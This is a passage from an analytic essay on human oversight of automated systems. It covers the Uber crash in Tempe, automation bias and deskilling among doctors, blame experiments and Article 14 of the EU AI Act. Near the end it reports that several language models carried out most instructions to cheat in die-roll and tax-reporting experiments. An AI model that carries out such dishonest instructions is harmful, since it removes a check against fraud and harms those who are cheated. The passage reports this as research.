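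The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. A system can fail this condition and still give the right answers. For example, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

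The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for its effects.

It follows from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory that a system can be under meaningful human control without a human supervisor. A driverless shuttle that runs between two airport terminals on a fenced track could qualify, even though nobody watches it run. It has to respond to only a few reasons, such as the need to stop for an obstacle and to keep its doors shut while it moves, and it does so reliably. Its chief engineer knows that it couldn't cope with pedestrians, which is why there is a fence, and she accepts that she must answer for any injury. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar suggestion about giving automated cars their own lanes.

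A supervisor does not guarantee control either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Nobody in the example meets both conditions, so they conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

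Under their theory, a person can have meaningful control of a system and still use it unacceptably, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. Tracking is also a matter of degree. In the pedestrian case, the taxi responded to the woman by braking, but it didn't respond to the fact that the oncoming lane was empty. Whether that was responsive enough depends on a threshold that somebody has to set, so two people could accept the theory and still disagree about the taxi. They would be less likely to disagree about the car that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018.

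### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe when a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her. There was no crosswalk, and tests later found drugs in her blood that can impair judgment. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a cabin camera.

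| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the software never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
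| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", directly ahead, with no room left to steer around it; the software holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Control passes to the operator | Turns the wheel |
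| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded its record of an object's movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something new and stationary.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If braking hard could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

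The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying how Herzberg walked. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

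Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. Previously, one employee watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. After the change, a single operator did both jobs with a tablet. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager.

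Vasquez put her phone at the bottom of the center console before setting off and streamed a television show on it for the whole drive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward it, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed she had not. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard.

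The car failed the tracking condition. Everybody involved had reason to want it to stop for a person in the road, wherever she crossed, but it could not reliably respond to that reason. The tracing condition also failed, much as it does in the weapon example. Uber's engineers knew that the software couldn't handle some emergencies and left those to the operator. The operator was responsible for handling emergencies but seems to have trusted the car, which had already driven her along this route 73 times.

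Uber's managers could object that the tracing condition requires only someone *in a position* to understand both the car's limits and their own responsibility, and that they themselves were in that position. This is a fair reading, but it wouldn't help them much, because if they satisfy the condition, responsibility for the crash traces back to them as well as to Vasquez.

### Attention and time

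The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. Researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and aviation accidents, and the NTSB had already found overreliance on automation in two Tesla crashes. The problem gets worse as machines become more reliable. A car that makes a mistake every few minutes keeps its supervisor alert, but Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

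Even a supervisor who looks up promptly may be too late. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second (about 67 mph) and its driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over. Before any braking starts, the car covers

30 m/s × 3 s = 90 m.

The car then has to stop. Police found that the Volvo in Tempe could slow by about 9 meters per second every second. At that rate, the braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 30² ÷ (2 × 9) = 50 meters. The car needs 140 meters in all, and it will hit at full speed anything less than 90 meters away.

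Uber's car was slower, at about 20 meters per second. Herzberg would have come into an attentive driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 74 meters away. If the operator had taken three seconds to respond, the car would have traveled 60 of those meters, leaving 14 to stop in when it needed about 22. It would still have been going roughly 25 mph at the point of impact. The NTSB's attentive operator must therefore react as quickly as someone who is already driving, even after half an hour or more with nothing to do. Vasquez's duty was barely achievable, whereas a duty to take over instantly would have been impossible to meet.

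### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors who use decision support usually have more time than drivers, and nothing happens until they decide. They can still miss the machine's errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

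These figures don't measure how often radiologists are misled at work. The study used no real AI, put no patients at risk, and gave wrong suggestions far more often than systems in clinical use do. The lower error rate of clinical systems may not be reassuring, though, since people watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails.

A machine can also mislead its supervisor by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but it shows that readers needed to check the areas the AI hadn't flagged as well as those it had.

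Training doctors to use AI does not always protect them from its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a randomized trial of doctors who diagnose with the help of ChatGPT. According to Sánchez, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and they could consult its advice or ignore it. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice that one group received on three of six cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. Because every doctor had been trained, the trial can't show how much the training helped, only that it wasn't enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing doctors the reasons for an AI's recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more.

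Perhaps people treat advice this way regardless of its source. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. But a machine's supervisor has the job of catching its errors, while a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion usually doesn't have the job of catching the colleague's.

### Losing the skill to take over

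A supervisor must also be able to do the work when the machine can't. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The clinics then used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors who had become used to it performed without it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for the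 patients' age and sex.

The study didn't assign clinics or periods at random, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined from using it. Alternatively, the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have found fewer of them. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

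Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. It may be more likely that they paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when working without it. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect, and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

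### Safer care, weaker checks

Doctors and machines can still work well together, and patients can benefit. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers. They had 44% less reading to do and were no more likely to raise false alarms.

But to preserve responsibility, a human supervisor has to catch the machine's errors, because those are the cases in which somebody will later ask who was responsible. Good average results don't show that the supervisor does this. A radiologist can find more cancers with AI than without it and still go along with most of the AI's mistakes.

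Keeping a person in charge may sometimes make the results worse. In a trial with 50 American doctors and six written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. This gives some support to Moor's point that an override can lead to deaths, but written cases are much tidier than patients, so it doesn't show that hospitals should leave diagnosis to the model. If a machine made fewer fatal errors working alone, giving the doctor the final say would put patients at greater risk. That would be hard to justify if the doctor could rarely tell when to overrule the machine.

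Other failures are impossible for an individual supervisor to detect. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how often the program was wrong overall. Hospitals that used the Therac-25 had a similar difficulty. The hospital, the manufacturer or the regulator has to collect the results and compare them.

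### The person nearest the crash

A human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the system and the organizations behind it. The American anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car's body that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that operators of drone swarms, which emergency services may use after disasters, can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Longo argues that blame tends to fall on these operators unless organizations spell out who is accountable for what.

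After the crash in Tempe, Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved some blame. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and she broke a rule she had been taught. Complacency may explain why an operator looks away from the road, but it is a weaker excuse for starting a television show before the drive.

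Uber deserved a good deal of the blame too. It gave one person a task that, in the NTSB's words, "humans are very poor at", and removed the colleague who would probably have noticed the phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its few checks of the cabin videos caught 18 operators breaking the rule by using phones, and it fired nine and retrained nine. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber made these changes within nine months, so it is hard to argue that it could not have done more before the crash.

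Another operator in the same seat, with no phone, might have kept her eyes on the road but let her mind wander after half an hour of uneventful driving, and noticed the woman with the bicycle a second too late. Herzberg would still have died, and the car would have been just as badly designed. Punishing this operator would be plainly unfair, because Uber had given her a task that few people could have kept doing. Vasquez's phone use makes her guiltier than the imagined operator, but it doesn't make Uber any less guilty, because blaming one person more doesn't require blaming another less. The law was unfair to Vasquez mostly because of how it treated everyone else.

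Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would add that supervisors have a duty to find out, before they start work, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot should check the aircraft's automation before relying on it, or have somebody competent check it, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The supervisor's duty is reasonable for pilots, who have long training and the authority to refuse an aircraft. It is harder on a test operator, who may understand the risk fully but have no say over how many people sit in the car.

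### The *Vincennes*

The officers of the USS *Vincennes* had more training and authority than any test driver, and they still shot down an airliner. The plane took off from the Iranian city of Bandar Abbas on July 3, 1988, and the cruiser fired on it about seven minutes later, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them and had sent a military signal.

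The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the errors to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. But the design contributed to the difficulty, because the displays gave the plane's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling. Sailors had to work that out by comparing successive readings during a battle.

The crew acted against correct information from the machine, which is the reverse of automation bias. Yet within the same few minutes, the captains of the two nearby ships deferred to Aegis over their own correct identification. Telling supervisors to be more skeptical of machines would have helped the captains but not the crew, who needed a display that made the right answer easy to see.

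Elish's metaphor only partly fits this case. The official account blamed people and left the reputation of Aegis intact, but those people suffered little for it. The Navy punished nobody, and in 1990 it gave the captain, Will Rogers, a medal for his service in command of the ship. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million in 1996 without admitting liability. Rogers gave the order to fire and had far more control over the outcome than an operator in a moral crumple zone, but the families still saw no one held to account. A supervisor with real control makes it possible to hold somebody responsible, but an institution that wants to protect its own officer can choose not to.

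### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as the circumstances require, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. Under Article 26, organizations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

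Companies do not have to comply yet. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the original starting date for most high-risk systems, which was August 2, 2026. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including software that sorts emergency calls and ranks emergency patients by priority, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as elevators. Military systems such as Aegis are exempt, and cars such as Uber's test car come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 would not directly cover either one.

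In 2022, after studying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the American scholar Ben Green published the best-known criticism of such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that by assuming people can, the policies give governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the staff who use them. Green would instead require an agency to show that it is appropriate to use an algorithm at all and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

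Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it already addresses much of this, since it makes designers responsible for oversight and warns about automation bias. The warning probably does little by itself. The 44 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had 20 hours of AI training, and wrong advice still misled them. The word "effectively" could do much more if regulators take it to require companies to test whether real overseers catch real errors. If regulators accept a stop button and a training course instead, Green's criticism will apply in full.

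Another reply is that supervisors are valuable even if they miss most errors, because a patient or bereaved family can question them. This is a good point about answerability if the supervisor can explain the decision. A doctor who examined the scan before looking at the AI's suggestion can explain why she agreed with it. If a doctor had 30 seconds to approve the suggestion, she can only repeat what was on the screen, and the family would learn more from whoever set the time limit.

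Green's alternative also has weaknesses, because institutions fail too. The FAA approved the 737 MAX, and the FDA left the Therac-25 in use after declaring it defective. Arizona let Uber test its cars without examining the company's safety plans. After the crash, the NTSB nevertheless gave the state advice close to what Green later proposed for governments. It recommended that developers submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate it before the state issues a permit.

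## Whom do people blame, and do they act worse when a machine acts for them?

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. One case can't show whether people generally blame a human more than a machine, since Vasquez had been watching television and a more careful operator might have received more sympathy. Psychologists test this by writing short stories about accidents, changing one detail at a time and asking people to rate how much blame each party deserves. This method is good at isolating which details change people's judgments, but nobody rating a story has lost a relative or has to live with a verdict. The ratings also can't settle whom people ought to blame, since a large majority could be wrong.

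### When the driver and the car both err

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote stories about cars with two drivers, one who steers and one who watches and can step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the first driver headed toward a pedestrian and the second failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. In others, the first was on a safe course and the second swerved into a pedestrian, so only the second was at fault.

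In one experiment, 786 Americans recruited online rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The average ratings for the stories with two mistakes appear in an earlier version of the paper, by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*:

| Who steers and who watches | Driver who steers | Driver who watches |
|---|---|---|
| Human steers, machine watches | 78 | 53 |
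| Machine steers, human watches | 57 | 73 |
| Two humans | 74 | 74 |
| Two machines | 68 | 69 |

People blamed a machine less for the same mistake when it shared the car with a human. General leniency toward machines doesn't explain this, because when only one driver erred, people blamed a machine (84) about as much as a human (87). They also didn't think the machine was less competent.

The difference was much smaller in the best sample, 2,000 people representative of the American population. After reading realistic newspaper articles about such crashes, they rated the human only 2.6 points higher than the car or its maker, compared with about 17 points in the first experiment. Awad and Levine stress that 33 of 40 demographic groups rated the human higher. They also argue that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers, so federal law should set the safety standards for these cars. A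 gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that argument, especially since the car or its maker still scored about 66.

The researchers also tested a car with no human driver. People gave its passenger a score of 33 after the car failed to swerve and killed a pedestrian, which suggests they might also blame the passenger in the driverless taxi, who had no duty to watch the road. However, they gave 36 to the industry behind an ordinary car driven by a human, so they may just have been reluctant to use the bottom of the scale.

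### Drivers with little chance to react

People are bad at monitoring machines, yet in the first experiment the human who watched got nearly as much blame as the human who steered. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this difficulty into account. Their 250 participants each read one of five stories, 50 per story. In every story, a car that has driven itself successfully for a long time meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver doesn't, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news on the car's screen, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

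Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. They rated distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points out of 100 lower than attentive drivers', and they thought less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. Yet they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and it made no significant difference whether the distraction was deliberate. They also didn't shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, and rated both far less responsible than the driver.

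So people would probably blame the imagined operator in Tempe, whose eyes stay on the road while her mind wanders, about as much as one who was choosing a podcast. That seems unfair. It also suggests that an operator can become a moral crumple zone even if no company encourages people to blame her.

But the conclusion that participants judged badly rests on the moral assumption that people should be held less responsible when they are less able to act at the critical moment. Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy could do nothing during her seizure, but they still hold her responsible because she chose to drive. Participants may have reasoned the same way about someone who chose to use an automated car. This reasoning works better for the podcast than for the daydream, since nobody can decide in advance never to daydream.

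Beckers and colleagues also asked about responsibility in a broad sense that covered causes, roles, law and morality, so someone who rated the driver's responsibility at 80 might have meant only that taking over was the driver's job. With 50 readers per story, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between deliberate and accidental distraction.

### Radiologists who overrule a correct machine

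Medical cases add a complication, because a doctor can make things worse for herself by disagreeing with a machine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient depended on what they heard about AI:

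- With no mention of AI, just over 56% sided with the patient.
- If an AI system had missed the bleeding too, half did.
- If the AI had found the bleeding, nearly three-quarters did.
- If the AI had missed it and jurors learned how often its all-clear is wrong, a third did.

Some of the extra blame for overruling the AI is reasonable. A warning is evidence, and a doctor who dismisses a correct warning from a colleague seems more careless than one who never received it. How careless it is to dismiss a warning depends on how often the warnings are wrong. Most alerts from the American sepsis program were false, so a doctor who ignored one was usually right to. Jurors see only the case in which the AI was right, because radiologists aren't sued for correctly overruling it. Telling jurors the AI's error rate partly makes up for this.

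The order in which a doctor looks at a scan and the AI's finding also affects how people judge the doctor. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of bleeding. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered irreversible brain damage, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's finding already available, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had looked once without the AI's finding and again with it, 52.9% did.

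This judgment has some merit, since a radiologist who forms her own view first is better able to answer for the decision. But the radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleeding twice, the second time after a warning. Hospitals now have a legal reason to require two readings whether or not this helps patients, and an experiment with mock jurors can't test whether it does.

Other studies concerned treatment instead of diagnosis. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient then came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical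 experts they appoint. They analyzed responses from 1,202 Americans, 248 German physicians and 1,358 other Germans. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| What the doctor did | American public | German physicians | German public |
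|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave a nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Americans judged the doctor 0.42 points more favorably when the AI supported the dose, whichever dose it was, and 0.29 points more favorably when the dose followed standard care. All three groups were hardest on the doctor who went against both the AI and standard care. The American results match those of 2021, so the pattern has lasted through several years of rapid change in AI. The differences are modest, though, and every participant read about the same invented patient. The analysis also excluded about half of the American participants, mostly because they didn't finish or failed attention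 checks.

Together, these experiments suggest that the threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to agree with the machine. This makes doctors a weaker check on it and could strengthen automation bias in those who would otherwise have trusted their own judgment.

### The demand for someone to blame

Danaher predicted a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused even though nobody deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen (2024) tested part of this prediction in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, using Sparrow's case of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Their final sample included 103 participants in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Half read that an experienced human pilot flew the aircraft, and half read that an AI did. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, the moral responsibility of the pilot (human or AI) and the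 general who had sent the aircraft.

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. On average they still rated the AI's responsibility above the middle of the scale, although in Japan the difference from the middle was not statistically significant. They also held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human. These differences roughly canceled out, so the average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

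It looks as if people have a fixed amount of blame to assign and divide it among whoever is available. Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher was right about human psychology, but their evidence is indirect, because they asked who was morally responsible and not whether anyone should be punished. Someone can hold a general responsible for a massacre without wanting him imprisoned. The story also described the AI as fully capable of making its own decisions, which may have encouraged participants to treat it as an agent. Since participants were willing to blame the machine, some of their desire to blame might be satisfied without a human scapegoat.

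Surveys cannot settle whether responsibility gaps exist, because they measure how much people blame someone, and the argument for gaps depends on whether anyone *deserves* blame. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, examines Danaher's move from the claim that people are born retributivists to the view that retribution is right. A widespread urge to punish might instead be a reason to help people overcome it.

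Surveys can still test philosophers' factual claims. Sparrow wrote that we typically balk at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but most of these participants didn't. One premise of the gap argument is that some of these harms seem to call for blame, and this result supports it if "seem" means "seem to ordinary people". A critic like Tigard, who thinks the demand for blame is illegitimate when no human is responsible, can accept the finding and say that ordinary people are mistaken.

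In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), people who delegated a harmful decision to a machine avoided punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person. Kneer and Christen describe this as consistent with their own result, because participants held their general less responsible for the AI's bombing than they held a human pilot for his own. But the relevant comparison is between delegating to a machine and delegating to a person, and there the two experiments point in opposite directions, since participants held the general more responsible when he sent a machine. Perhaps people expect a general to watch a weapon more closely than he would an officer, or perhaps they are more willing to call someone responsible than to punish him, but neither experiment can show which explanation is right.

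### Feeling less in control

Delegation may change how people who delegate feel, as well as how others judge them. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the *sense of agency*. They often measure it indirectly through *intentional binding*, an illusion in which the time between a voluntary action and its effect seems shorter than it is. A weaker illusion is a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

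Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, looked for this effect in people supervising a simulated aircraft. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, an alarm warned of a conflict with another aircraft. The participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out, then estimated how long the simulator took to report success. The researchers automated these steps to four different degrees. The more they automated, the longer the interval seemed to participants, and these estimates were related to how much control participants said they had.

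The participants may have been right to feel less responsible, since someone who only presses the last button has contributed less than someone who chose the heading. But the feeling itself doesn't make a person less responsible. The practical worry is that people who feel detached from an outcome may take less care over it, but an experiment in which people estimate time intervals in a simulator can't show that they do.

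This detachment also occurs without machines. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. The people who obeyed the orders also had a weaker sense of agency.

### Cheating through a machine

The best evidence on behavior comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They paid participants to report ten rolls of a die that appeared on a screen, at one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Anyone could earn more by lying. In their first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the program:

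| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2" | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages were nearly the same among those who did. Köbis and colleagues favor the explanation that people are reluctant to lie because they don't like to see themselves as dishonest. Writing "if it is a 1, report a 6" forces a person to see the lie, but they can turn a dial toward profit without spelling it out.

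The dial exaggerates the effect somewhat. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, which is close to what happened. The number of dishonest options can't fully explain the result, because when people wrote rules instead, only one of the 46,656 possible sets was honest and about three-quarters of people wrote it. But a middle setting on the dial looks like a sensible compromise between accuracy and profit, so some people who chose it may not have thought of it as a request to lie.

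The stakes were also tiny. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly, so reporting all sixes earned an extra 25 cents. People might lie less if a lie could kill someone, or more if it could earn them a lot of money.

How vague the instructions are seems to matter more than whether a machine receives them. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a second game, participants had to report earnings and owed a 35% tax on them, which went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income (83%) than people (85%).

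Human and machine agents differed much more. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing lost them money. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of these instructions and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. The models obeyed less often in the tax game, but still more than half the time. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, whereas most of the models still cheated in the die game after general reminders about honesty. All four models are now well behind the best ones, so these percentages may not apply to current systems. The general concern will remain, because a person who receives a bad order may refuse it, and using a machine that obeys removes that check.

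Other experiments on delegation have more mixed results. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people playing economic games let a language model make more than half of their decisions about whether to trust another player. They may have wanted to avoid blame for selfish choices, but delegating also spared them from writing a justification, so some probably did it to save effort. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Delegating to people can also make us selfish. The same paper cites an older experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the one who gave the least away.

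None of these games put a life at risk, but the developer of the driverless taxi instructed its software much as the participants who cheated most did, by choosing examples and setting goals. A manager who would never write "accept more danger to pedestrians to save two minutes" might approve a goal that gives more weight to journey time and not ask what the car will do to achieve it. If that car then killed someone, the manager could truthfully say that nobody told it to take the risk. This would be a poor excuse if the manager had chosen a vague goal to avoid knowing, because the gap argument applies only to people who could not have foreseen what a machine would do.

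## Is it fair to put people at risk from a machine's decisions?

Suppose human drivers in one country kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. The automated cars hardly ever hit each other, but they are slightly worse than people at predicting what pedestrians will do. Replacing the drivers would cut total deaths from 100 to 70 but raise pedestrian deaths by a quarter. In this example, pedestrians are the ones with a complaint, although operators who take the blame for a machine and companies that have to pay for one may also be treated unfairly.

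### Fewer deaths, but more of them on foot

Anyone who cares only about total harm will favor the change, because each year 40 fewer occupants die and 10 more pedestrians do, a net saving of 30 lives. Weighing the deaths differently would reverse that verdict only if a pedestrian's death counted as more than four times as bad as an occupant's, and hardly anyone believes that. But the total would be the same if the ten extra victims were all children, or all people too poor to ride, and many people would want to know whether this was so before agreeing.

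We could ask instead whether each person could accept the change before anyone knows who will be hurt. That depends on how people travel. If the country has a million people who each ride and walk as much as everyone else, everyone's yearly risk of death falls from 100 to 70 in a million, and nobody has a reason to object. Now suppose that 200,000 of them never ride in cars, and that walking is equally risky for everyone.

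| Yearly deaths per million people | Human driving | Automated driving | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 people who ride and walk | 115 | 75 | −40 |
| 200,000 people who only walk | 40 | 50 | +10 |

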